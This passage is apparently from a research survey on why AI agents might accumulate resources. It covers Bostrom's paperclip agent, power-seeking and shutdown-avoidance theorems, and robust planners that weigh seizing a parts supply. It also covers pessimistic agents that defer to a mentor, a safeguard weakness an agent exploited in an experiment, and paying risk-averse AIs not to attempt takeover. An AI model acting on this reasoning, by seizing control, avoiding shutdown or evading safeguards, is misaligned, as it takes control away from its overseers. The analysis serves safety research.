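To see how much depends on the condition, suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. The agent has made the paperclips and thinks there is a 1% chance that something is wrong. Each unit of resources it spends on checking and repairs halves the remaining chance of failure, so the nth unit is worth 0.01/2ⁿ. The agent keeps spending as long as the next unit is worth more than it costs. The table also shows a case where the value of each further unit falls more slowly, because the chance of failure after n units is 1% divided by n + 1.

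| Cost of a unit | Units used if each halves the chance of failure | Units used in the slower case |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 13 | 99 |
| One billionth | 23 | 3,161 |
| One trillionth | 33 | 99,999 |
| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

Any positive penalty per unit of resources makes the agent stop at some point. When each unit halves the risk, making the penalty a thousand times smaller adds only ten units. In the slower case, the same reduction multiplies the total by about 32, so an agent with a tiny penalty might still use a lot.

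The household with log utility stopped saving because saving meant consuming less today, and impatience would have made it stop sooner. The paperclip agent gains nothing from using resources early, so impatience does not limit its reserve. It is more like a central bank that can hold reserves for free.

Counting paperclips is harmless in itself. If the agent uses a spare camera to count them, the camera is a hedge, but taking over people's computers to count more carefully is control expansion, even though the purpose is the same.

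### What could take the place of impatience

According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an agent will use every joule of energy it can get if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. A substitute for impatience has to make this condition false.

The most direct way is to write a small penalty into the goal for every unit of resources the agent uses. Bostrom points out that an agent with mature technology could colonise much of the universe by building a single self-reproducing space probe. If the goal penalises only the agent's own effort, the penalty per unit falls towards zero as the probes multiply, so the goal would also have to penalise everything the probes use. Giving the agent a second goal is less effective. The agent would use less of its resources to count paperclips because it had another use for them, but if it could never be sure it had achieved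 the second goal either, it would still want everything it could get.

Designers could also make the agent impatient by having it discount the future. Bostrom replies that an exponential discount rate shrinks future costs along with future benefits. At 4% a year, the benefits of a probe launched a century from now count for less than 2% of their full value, but so does the cost of launching it, so a launch that was worthwhile before discounting mostly remains so. Discounting would deter the agent from slow investments, as it deters a household from saving. A project that pays off after 500 years keeps about a billionth of its benefit, while its cost today counts in full. But discounting would not deter the agent from projects that pay off quickly or cost nothing, and it may give the agent a reason to hurry.

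A deadline is more promising. If the goal is for a million paperclips to exist at noon on Friday, nothing the agent does on Friday afternoon can help. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, suggests that short time horizons make investing in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task. But an agent told to make the paperclips "as soon as possible", with no deadline, might make them quickly and then check them forever. Even with a deadline, the agent can gather whatever it can before Friday, which could be a lot for a very capable system. And if its owners want a million paperclips every year, the agent always has next year's target to protect. Having a future target might restrain the agent, because seizing resources could provoke people into closing the factory, or it might give the agent a reason to make sure they can't.

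Designers could instead let the agent accept any plan whose chance of success reaches a stated level. If the level is 99.9% and each unit halves the risk, the agent needs four units and gains nothing from a fifth. But it also has no reason to prefer a plan that uses four units to one that uses the whole solar system. According to a commentary on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom sees no guarantee that an AI would reach its threshold in a way that people would find natural. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, add that the agent could reliably pass such a test by building a powerful sub-agent that maximises. Designers could require the passing plan that uses the fewest resources, but they would then have to define resource use correctly.

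Finally, the goal could penalise side effects. One method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Alexander Turner, who helped develop it, discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent would be penalised for acquiring large stocks of money or energy, because they would help it pursue almost any goal. According to Arbital, an agent would take only the minimum it needs if it had both an impact penalty and a goal that it could satisfy with bounded effort, in a bounded region of space and time. But designers may leave gaps in the penalty. For example, an agent whose goal requires it to keep its off-switch might build successors without one.

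### Taking from places the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a mathematical model to study when an agent would take resources from a part of the universe it has no interest in. They divide the universe into separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and actions may need resources, use them up or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total value.

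A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it uses and yields some extra. For example, solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent can achieve a total value of 100 in the other regions without this region's resources, and 103 with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal plan takes resources from it. This also holds if the agent cares about the region but values its best state only 2 more than its worst. If the difference is 5, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may leave the region alone.

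An agent that cares about a region may not protect the people in it. In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region contains bits set to 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and it can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip a bit. If it gives a region no weight, it burns nearly everything there, provided it has enough 0s to flip elsewhere. If it gives the region some weight, it leaves at most one 0, since it can burn one 0 to flip another. People who live in the region and like some of their 0s lose out either way.

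Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI system could take energy from both Earth and space. They are responding to some people's expectation that such systems would leave Earth alone because space has far more energy. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, so an agent would leave that energy uncollected only if collecting it used more resources than the energy was worth.

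The model makes strong assumptions. The agent knows exactly what its actions will do and always finds the best plan. Extra resources never harm it, and regions affect one another only through the resources it holds. Other agents may resist it, but the agent must be able to predict what they will do.

Because the model has no uncertainty, it does not support Bostrom's fixed-target argument. If an agent told to make a million paperclips knows that it already has enough resources to do so, it cannot do better by acquiring more. Stopping is therefore optimal, though acquiring more might be too.

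### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what an agent would do under many different goals. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so its best choice is to end up in the state with the highest reward. The rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so staying on is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters.

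Turner and colleagues proved that in an example like this one, at least half the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters. The share can be much higher in a richer environment. In Pac-Man, they suggest, perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately optimal.

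The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second, however much the agent discounts the future. A further result, that agents tend to head for larger sets of possible final states, requires an agent that maximises average reward.

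These theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a perfectly optimal plan. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and Tadepalli relax several of these assumptions and find similar tendencies in agents that accept any plan above a threshold. The key condition in their account is that the process that produces the agent could be redirected toward many different goals.

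Neither result shows that real AI systems will accumulate resources at other people's expense. Thorstad notes that Turner and his co-authors offer this only as a conjecture. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner makes no claims about when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that an agent can seek power in Turner's sense without threatening anyone. An agent that wants to save the whales would also benefit from staying switched on and keeping its options open. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The paperclip agent has no such concerns because Bostrom's example gives it only one goal. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against the idea that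 people will build agents like the one in the example.

He also questions whether counting goals can predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this predicts behaviour, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make agents safe. Replying that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally means giving up on counting states as a guide to behaviour.

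The second reply seems right, and it shows that the theorem's prediction depends on how finely a modeller divides up the world. The reply does not affect Bostrom's argument, which does not involve counting states. The paperclip agent would avoid Dreamland because it couldn't check its paperclips from there.

A related objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it is not mere luck that he values helping her more. The best reply, which draws on Turner and Tadepalli's work, is that if a training process can produce many different goals, and most of them favour power-seeking, then designers need precise control over which goal it produces. The theorems do not establish how much control designers can have, because that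 depends on training methods.

Thorstad (2024) makes a similar point about the Bit Universe in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The designers choose how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live, so they could make that weight large. The agent would then bring resources into the region instead of stripping it. But in the example, the agent would still rearrange the region to suit its own values, so designers need to get those values right as well as the weight.

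Thorstad also suggests limiting the agent's utility or making it risk-averse. Neither would restrain the fixed-target agent. Its utility is already capped at 1, and because there are only two possible outcomes, a risk-averse agent would want the highest chance of success, just as a risk-neutral one does. His more promising suggestion is to have the agent ignore any action that people would be too likely to judge catastrophic. This would rule out seizing the planet to recount paperclips, provided the agent estimated people's judgments well.

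Thorstad also doubts that an AI system could be clever enough to overpower humanity yet too foolish to understand what people meant by an instruction. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and explained why. Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that an AI may understand what its programmers meant without having that as its goal. GPT-4o's answer is decent evidence that it understood the implied limits, but only weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real resources.

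### Gathering without caution

All the agents in these arguments maximise expected value, and none needs to be averse to uncertainty. The fixed-target agent gathers resources because it is uncertain, so its behaviour fits the definition of precautionary saving. But this behaviour requires only a preference for a higher chance of success, not prudence or ambiguity aversion.

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would gather resources even if it knew exactly how many paperclips it had, and so would the agent in the Bit Universe, which faces no uncertainty. Seeing an AI system acquire computers is therefore not enough to tell whether it is being cautious. A better test would be to reduce the system's uncertainty, for example by giving it an inspection report it has good reason to trust. The fixed-target agent would then have less reason to acquire more computers, while the agent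 that wants as many paperclips as possible would have as much reason as before.

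## A worst-case planner that can buy spares, ask a person or seize the supply

The paperclip agent gathers resources because they raise its estimated chance of success. An agent that plans for the worst case evaluates how much the same resources would help if its estimates were badly wrong, and it may find that something else would help more. Researchers often model such an agent with a robust Markov decision process, which applies maximin to a series of decisions.

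### Planning for the worst transitions

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from the ordinary Markov decision process, the model used in the power-seeking theorems. In this model, transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward.

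Transition probabilities mostly come from data, and errors in them can lead to a bad policy. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, therefore gave the planner an uncertainty set for each action in each state. Iyengar proved that, under a condition explained below, the worst-case value V of a state s satisfies

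V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[r + λV(s′)] }.

P(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and λ is the discount factor. The inner part finds the worst transition probabilities for each action, and the outer part picks the action with the best worst-case result. This is the worst-case form of the Bellman equation, and a planner can use it to work backwards from the values of later states to the best action now.

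Researchers imagine that an opponent called nature picks the probabilities. The equation is correct only if nature's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for any other. This condition, called rectangularity, can make a planner more cautious than its knowledge justifies.

Iyengar's example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Someone draws a ball, first reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose the planner knows that between 15 and 45 balls are blue. A third of the balls are red, so a bet that pays 100 for red is worth 33.3. But if the planner assumes the worst case separately at each stage, it assumes 15 blue balls for the first announcement, which leaves only a 50% chance that the ball is not green. For the second, it assumes 45 blue balls, so only 30 of the 75 balls that are not green are red. It therefore calculates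 the chance of red as 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and values the bet at 20.

Iyengar thinks the condition suits road traffic better than data networks, because road delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, while far less time passes between visits to the same point in a data network. Without the condition, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), even finding the worst case of a given policy may be NP-hard, which makes large problems impractical to solve, and the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

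*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adopts a compromise in which nature chooses separately for each state but not necessarily for each action. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability p, and the other leads there with probability 1 − p. If p could be anything, either action might be certain to fail, but a planner that tosses a coin between them has a 50% chance of reaching the good state whatever p is. If nature could choose separately for each action, it would make both fail and the coin wouldn't help. So a planner that accounts for how its dangers are connected can sometimes protect itself without acquiring anything.

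Worst-case planning need not change much of what an agent does. Iyengar simulated problems with 100 or 200 states in which the planner had to decide when to stop a random process. The robust policy for a 95% confidence level earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy when the estimated probabilities were right, but more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. He suggests that the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

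### Four ways to finish a task

This example is hypothetical, with numbers chosen only for easy comparison. An AI agent has one task, worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It can proceed with the equipment it has, buy a spare part, ask a person for help, or seize the whole supply of parts.

| Option | Cost | Chance of success | Best estimate | Value at best estimate | Value in the worst case |
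|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 60% to 95% | 90% | 90 | 60 |
| Buy a spare | 10 | 85% to 98% | 95% | 85 | 75 |
| Ask a person | 2 | 80% to 95% | 90% | 88 | 78 |
| Seize the supply | 15 | At least 95% if unopposed, 0% if blocked | Not needed | At most 85 | 80 if unopposed |

There is no later stage, so the worst-case Bellman equation reduces to the formula in the last column, 100 times the lowest chance of success minus the cost.

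Suppose first that the agent can only proceed or buy a spare. Its best estimates value proceeding at 90 and buying the spare at 85, so it proceeds if it trusts them. Under maximin it buys the spare, because the worst case is then 75 instead of 60. Ambiguity about its chances leads it to hold a reserve, as predicted.

Now let it seize the supply as well. Let q be the highest chance of being blocked that the agent considers possible. The worst-case value of seizing is then

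95(1 − q) − 15 = 80 − 95q,

which is more than the spare's 75 only if q is below about 5%. An agent that trusts its estimates would not seize the supply even if nobody could stop it, since certain success would bring only 85 and proceeding brings 90. In this example, only the cautious agent has a reason to take control.

Asking a person is worth 78 in the worst case, more than buying a spare, so the agent defers to the person unless q is below about 2%. It defers because asking reduces its payoff only slightly and the person is fairly reliable, not because it respects human authority.

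The agent's preference for asking is therefore fragile. It counts a person's refusal as a failure of the task. If it thinks that refusals and mistakes could reduce the chance of success to 70%, asking is worth 68 and the agent buys the spare instead. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people who need the parts, because the worst case is defined only by the agent's own goal. Designers could subtract that harm from the value of seizing. Subtracting 5 would make seizing no better than buying the spare, even if nobody resisted.

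Doubt about whether the spare will work can make an agent less willing to buy it and more willing to seize the supply. If the spare may be useless, the lower bound on success is still 60%, and buying the spare has a worst-case value of 50. Given a choice between proceeding and buying the spare, the agent now proceeds, much as a household saves less when its savings may lose their value in a bad year. An agent that has nobody to ask now compares seizing with the 60 it gets from proceeding, so it will seize the supply if q is below about 21%, rather than 5%. If it can ask a person, the limit stays at about 2%.

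### Evidence that removes the motive

The result in this example depends mostly on the 60% lower bound for proceeding. Iyengar shows how to derive such bounds from data. His uncertainty set contains every probability whose relative entropy from the observed frequencies is below a limit, and the limit shrinks as observations accumulate.

Suppose the agent has seen 90% of similar tasks succeed. At the 95% confidence level, Iyengar's formula gives these lower bounds:

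| Tasks observed | Lowest chance of success in the set |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 88% |

After 100 tasks, proceeding is worth 84 in the worst case. That is more than buying the spare, asking the person or even seizing the supply unopposed, if the values of those options stay the same. The agent is as averse to ambiguity as before, but it no longer has a reason to buy, ask or seize.

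This happens only if the set shrinks as evidence comes in, which maximin does not require. With a fixed rectangular set, the planner assumes the worst case again at every step, so a thousand successes do not narrow the range of outcomes it plans for next.

### Budget

Even a very cautious agent cannot buy a spare that costs more than its budget. With a budget of 8, the agent in the example can ask a person but cannot buy a spare or seize the supply. With a budget of 1, it can only proceed, which is the option with the worst downside. A poor agent's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about its attitude to uncertainty, just as low savings are weak evidence about a poor household's attitude.

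A tight budget also gives the agent a reason to want money. If it has nobody to ask, raising its budget from 0 to 10 improves its worst-case result from 60 to 75. If it can ask a person at a cost of 2, a budget of 10 gives it no better a worst-case result than a budget of 2.

The price of spares limits how many the agent buys, just as the cost of checking limited the paperclip agent. If each spare removed five-eighths of the remaining worst-case risk, as the first does, the agent would buy only one at a price of 10 each, but would always gain from another if spares were free.

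That gain continues endlessly only if the spares fail independently. If one fault could disable all of them, a second spare would not improve the worst case, and a maximin planner would have no reason to take it even if it were free. The prediction assumes that more resources would help against any remaining danger, but a worst-case planner concentrates on the dangers against which they may help least.

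### Horizon

Suppose the agent will face the same task repeatedly and can buy a durable spare for 30 that adds 25 to the worst-case value of each task. For a single task, buying the spare yields 60 + 25 − 30 = 55, which is less than the 60 from proceeding without it. For two tasks, buying it yields 140, compared with 120 for proceeding without it, and the advantage grows with each further task. Asking a person each time yields 78 per task, so buying the spare is better than asking only if there are at least five tasks.

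Impatience can cancel this effect. If the agent gives each task a tenth of the weight of the one before, the spare's total benefit never exceeds 27.8, so the agent never buys it.

An agent that expects to do more tasks has more to lose if people switch it off for trying to seize the supply, but it also has more to gain if its control lasts. The table shows the highest q at which the agent would still try to seize the supply rather than ask a person every time, assuming that a blocked agent does no further tasks.

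| Number of tasks | Control helps with one task only | Control lasts for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 16% |

When control helps only once, the agent risks its whole future for a gain of 2, seizing the supply for the first task and then going back to asking. When control lasts, the agent pays the cost once and gains 17 on every task, so it accepts a much larger risk. A long horizon therefore makes an agent dangerous mainly when the agent can keep what it takes. A durable hedge helps here too, since making the spare that costs 30 available lowers the limit for ten tasks of lasting control from about 16% to 12%.

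### An agent that hands over to a mentor

The agent in the example knows the range of success rates for each option. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out that a real agent may have no safe way to learn such ranges. Robust methods like Iyengar's require approximate transition probabilities for every state, including the disastrous ones, and an agent would have to visit a state to estimate its probabilities.

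Cohen and Hutter's own agent does not need to. It has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy that people already trust, and at each step it does the following:

1. It assigns a probability to each of many world-models. These are hypotheses about what it will observe, and what reward it will get, after any series of actions. It updates the probabilities as it learns.
2. It takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. These models form its uncertainty set.
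3. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is best.
4. It draws one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever the worst-case value of the agent's plan is zero.

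Suppose four models have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and only the last predicts that a certain plan will end in disaster. With β = 0.9, the agent includes only the first three models and ignores that prediction. With β = 0.97, it includes all four and avoids the plan.

Cohen and Hutter's agent judges its own plan by the worst model in the set but judges its mentor by a random draw. In the four-option example, the best plan without help is worth 75 in the worst case. If the draw puts the mentor's result at 85, this agent defers when the random margin is less than 10, even if the mentor's worst case is far below 75. The four-option agent would not ask such an unreliable person. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore defers partly because it is pessimistic and partly because its designers gave it a rule that favours deferring.

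### What the theorem guarantees

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns unprecedented events, those that have never happened in the agent's history. If a program can check for such an event within certain limits on time and memory, and β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first. Designers do not have to know which event to worry about.

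The proof uses a pessimistic copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both models fit every observation equally well, so the copy's probability stays a constant fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the uncertainty set, and any plan that causes the event immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds a better plan or hands over.

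The probability that the guarantee holds over the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the probability the agent gave the true model at the start, and c is the copy's starting probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter note that the mentor could act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the truth. If that raised w to 50%, β = 0.999975 would be enough.

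If no one has seized the supply before, doing so would be an unprecedented event, and by a corollary of the theorem, causing such an event is probably of no instrumental use to the agent. The same reasoning applies to large reserves. Suppose the agent has never held more than 1,000 parts. An order that takes it past 1,000 would be a new event that is easy to check for, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that order to its mentor. Pessimism thus restrains accumulation, because the agent treats an unfamiliar level of wealth as a danger in itself.

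This particular protection ends if the mentor corners the market in parts even once, because that sets a precedent. If the mentor hoards habitually, the agent may learn to do the same.

The guarantee also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models and that actual rewards never fall to zero, although the agent thinks they might. Anyone running the agent exactly would have to use a very simple class of models. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of a handover goes to zero, but not how long either takes.

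Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that could seize the keyboard on which people enter its reward. Reward is whatever someone types in one plausible world-model, and how satisfied the operators are in another. A pessimistic agent that considers both would expect little reward from taking the keyboard, because that would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

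Cohen's post introducing *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* acknowledges that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts and is almost certainly less likely to outperform people. *Safety cases for Pessimism* describes the extreme case, in which the agent cannot act at all because every action could plausibly end badly. The proposed remedy is more training data, since plausible models must fit the evidence that some actions turned out fine.

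### Simpler agents and weaker safeguards

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar result without maximin. Their agent takes an ordinary average over its world-models. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, trying something new can raise its rewards only slightly, but it believes the loss could be large.

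Suppose L is 100 and the agent's routine reliably earns 0.8. A new plan that would earn 1 is worth trying only if its chance of earning −100 instead is below about 0.2%. The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or lower, which for the routine happens when the chance of earning −100 reaches about 1.8%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that when a simple event happens for the first time, a mentor causes it, not the agent's own optimising. Their safety bound is tighter than the one from 2020, and the agent can learn from several mentors. They also show that the agent catches up with the best mentor, with a total shortfall that grows roughly as the two-thirds power of time. To do this, the agent hands control to mentors at random as well as when it expects trouble, and the random handovers become rare only slowly. On the schedule in their theorem, with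 a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

A more common safeguard limits how far an agent may depart from a model that imitates trusted people. Developers of language models do this with a penalty on relative entropy, the same measure that limited the imaginary opponent in robust control. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in this safeguard. A good imitator cannot be sure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to many simple behaviours that they would never choose. The agent can wait for something new to happen and then adopt one of those behaviours with little penalty. The limit may not stop the agent from taking control from people if near-maximal reward requires it. In an experiment in the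 paper, an agent based on the language model Mixtral exploited its base model in this way, with results that Cohen and colleagues call bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when uncertain would avoid the problem, but nobody can yet run one to test this.

Other researchers study simpler agents that ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Small risks accumulate in this product, so a 99.9% chance of safety at every step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. The aim is for the agent to become nearly as safe as the mentor it asks, while asking less and less often. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone when its situation is close to one it has asked about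 before, and otherwise asks. These agents respond to uncertainty by getting information, which requires neither a reserve nor control over anyone else.

Any practical version would have to rely on learned predictions, and small errors in them could stop an agent from asking when it should. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows how to correct for this in a model with a finite horizon. The agent hands over when the value it expects falls to a threshold, and if its predictions are off by at most b, it should raise that threshold by (L + 1)b. With L = 100 and a threshold of −1, an error of 1% raises the threshold to 0.01, so an agent that expects 0.8 from its routine can still act. An error of 2% raises it to 1.02, which is more than the agent could ever earn, so it would always hand over.

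## A risk-averse AI that is offered a wage

Cohen and Hutter's agent hands decisions to a mentor because its designers gave it a rule for doing so. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published in June 2026, proposes paying the AI instead. Suppose an AI ends up wanting paperclips, although its developers intended something else. If it starts making them openly, people will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to take over. A wage that it can spend on paperclips would give it a reason not to risk that.

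The difficulty is the size of the wage. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and that thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, will cooperate only for more than half the universe. Forethought therefore proposes training AI systems to have, at least roughly, the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is wealth in dollars, including the present value of future pay. Utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and a larger a makes it rise faster. At a = 0.01, $100 brings the AI 63% of the way to the maximum and $500 brings it 99.3% of the way.

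Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because their measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals a at every level of wealth. The AI may want money only as a means to another goal, such as following instructions or making paperclips, so long as it has this attitude to risks over money. Developers would still try to give the AI good goals, and paying it to cooperate would be a fallback in case they failed.

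### The wage that prevents a takeover

Let a = 0.01, and suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of success. Failure leaves the AI with nothing, and success brings so much wealth that its utility is practically 1. The attempt is then worth 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay the promised amount x. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

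which means that e^(−0.01x) must be below 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. The payment must therefore exceed 100 × ln 51, or about $393. (Forethought gives the figure as about $394.) This is a present value. If the AI discounts future pay at 10% a year, it comes to roughly 10 cents a day.

With p as the chance of payment and q as the chance of a successful takeover, the general condition is

x > (1/a) × ln[p/(p − q)].

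| Chance of payment | Chance of successful takeover | Payment needed at a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 60% | 50% | $179 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 90% | 90% | No payment is enough |

Because the AI's utility has a ceiling, the value of the universe does not appear in the formula, and the AI's choice depends on whether payment is more likely than a successful takeover. Forethought accepts that a very powerful system may be so sure of winning that no promise of payment would dissuade it. But it hopes that weaker systems, or the same system earlier in training, will be less sure, and that their paid work will help people align the stronger ones.

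Forethought thinks a clever AI is unlikely to reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, foolish as that looks, because the AI maximises expected utility consistently and nobody can exploit it through a series of trades. Repeating a bet doesn't make the AI accept it either. It refuses a bet with random gain Y whenever the average of e^(−aY) is above 1. For n independent bets of the same kind, the relevant average is that number to the power n, which is also above 1, so the AI refuses these too. Agents with other kinds of risk aversion may refuse one such bet and accept a hundred.

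### Too much caution and too little

If caution prevents takeovers, more of it might seem better. Forethought's counterexample is an AI that can either accept the 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At a = 0.01, the offer is worth 0.50 and the theft 0.09, so the AI cooperates. For a much more cautious AI, $10 is already a large part of what it could ever want. The offer is then worth practically 0.51, and the AI steals if

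0.99(1 − e^(−10a)) > 0.51,

which holds once a exceeds about 0.07.

Even the AI with a = 0.01 would rather steal than accept this offer if it could take more than about $70 at the same odds. An unlimited wage would raise that threshold only to about $72, because the AI would still doubt that anyone would pay it. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid the $394, it would prefer theft only if it could take more than $394. Caution makes small, safe thefts more attractive than large, risky ones, and developers can counter this better by making payment more reliable than by raising the wage.

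A less cautious AI could also be dissuaded from the same takeover. If *a* is one millionth, the AI is almost neutral towards gambles of $1,000, but about $3.9 million would still be enough to dissuade it. That is around $1,000 a day, which Forethought considers affordable for a system whose daily work would be worth much more.

### Saving and investing

With this utility function, uncertain income from other sources does not affect the AI's choices between gambles if that income is independent of them. Suppose an independent random amount Z is added to every option. The average of e^(−a(w + Z)) is the average of e^(−aw) times the average of e^(−aZ). The second factor is the same for all options, so adding Z does not change their ranking. Developers can therefore tell which choice to reward in training without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is, or whether it counts the money of other copies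 of itself as its own.

Uncertain income can still make the AI save. The following calculation is not Forethought's. Suppose the AI gets utility from what it spends in each of two periods, weighs them equally and earns no interest. It has income m now, while its income y next period follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. If it saves h, the first-order condition is

e^(−a(m − h)) = E[e^(−a(y + h))] = e^(−a(m + h) + a²s²/2),

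and so

h = as²/4.

With a = 0.01 and s = $100, the AI saves $25. Kimball's measure gives the same answer. Prudence equals a at every level of wealth, so the risk has the same effect on saving as a sure loss of 0.01 × 5,000, or $50. The AI cuts its present spending by half of that.

The AI saves $25 whether it is rich or poor. A buffer-stock household's precautionary motive fades as its wealth grows, but this one never does, so it cannot produce a target. Suppose the AI lives indefinitely, earns 3% interest and discounts the future at the same rate. If we ignore the fact that spending cannot be negative, its wealth grows by about $1.46 a year on average, forever. A discount rate only 0.04 percentage points higher would stop the growth, and anything above that would make its wealth shrink. Impatience again decides whether accumulation stops. (If utility depends only on total wealth, as Forethought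 defines it, the AI does not care when it spends and has no precautionary motive to spread its spending over time.)

The growth in this example is slow, but critics worry that AI systems could save their wages and gradually gain control of society. Forethought replies that 10 cents a day adds little to the power of systems that may be running companies and advising governments anyway. It compares the wage to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals, who already command troops. People would also probably shut down any AI they saw spending its money suspiciously. And the AI would be too cautious to invest, so it would find it very hard to become rich.

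The last point is easy to check with the figures from Merton's problem, where the bank pays 2% and a risky asset returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 20%. Over one year, an AI with a = 0.01 puts

(0.06 − 0.02)/(0.01 × 0.2²) = $100

into the risky asset, whether it owns $1,000 or $1 billion. On average this earns it $4 more than the bank would. Doubt about the return would shrink the investment further, as it did for Biagini and Pınar's investor. But with a equal to one millionth, the AI would invest $1 million, so developers who choose a less cautious AI also weaken this safeguard.

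The reassurance about small wages is less convincing. Forethought recommends paying every running copy of the AI, and says developers could pay tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum as a margin for error. A million copies earning a thousand times the minimum would together receive about $39 billion a year. If they pooled it, they would have a large reserve without making a risky investment, and safety would depend mainly on how well people checked the copies' spending.

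Diminishing marginal utility would also stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had finished a task, as a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested, but only if getting those resources had some downside. At $500, another dollar still adds about 0.00007 to the AI's utility, so it would take a dollar that was free and risk-free. But it would not accept more than a 0.7% risk of losing everything, even for unlimited wealth. This kind of risk aversion limits the risks an AI will take to get resources without limiting how much it would like to have.

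### Takeover to prevent a catastrophe

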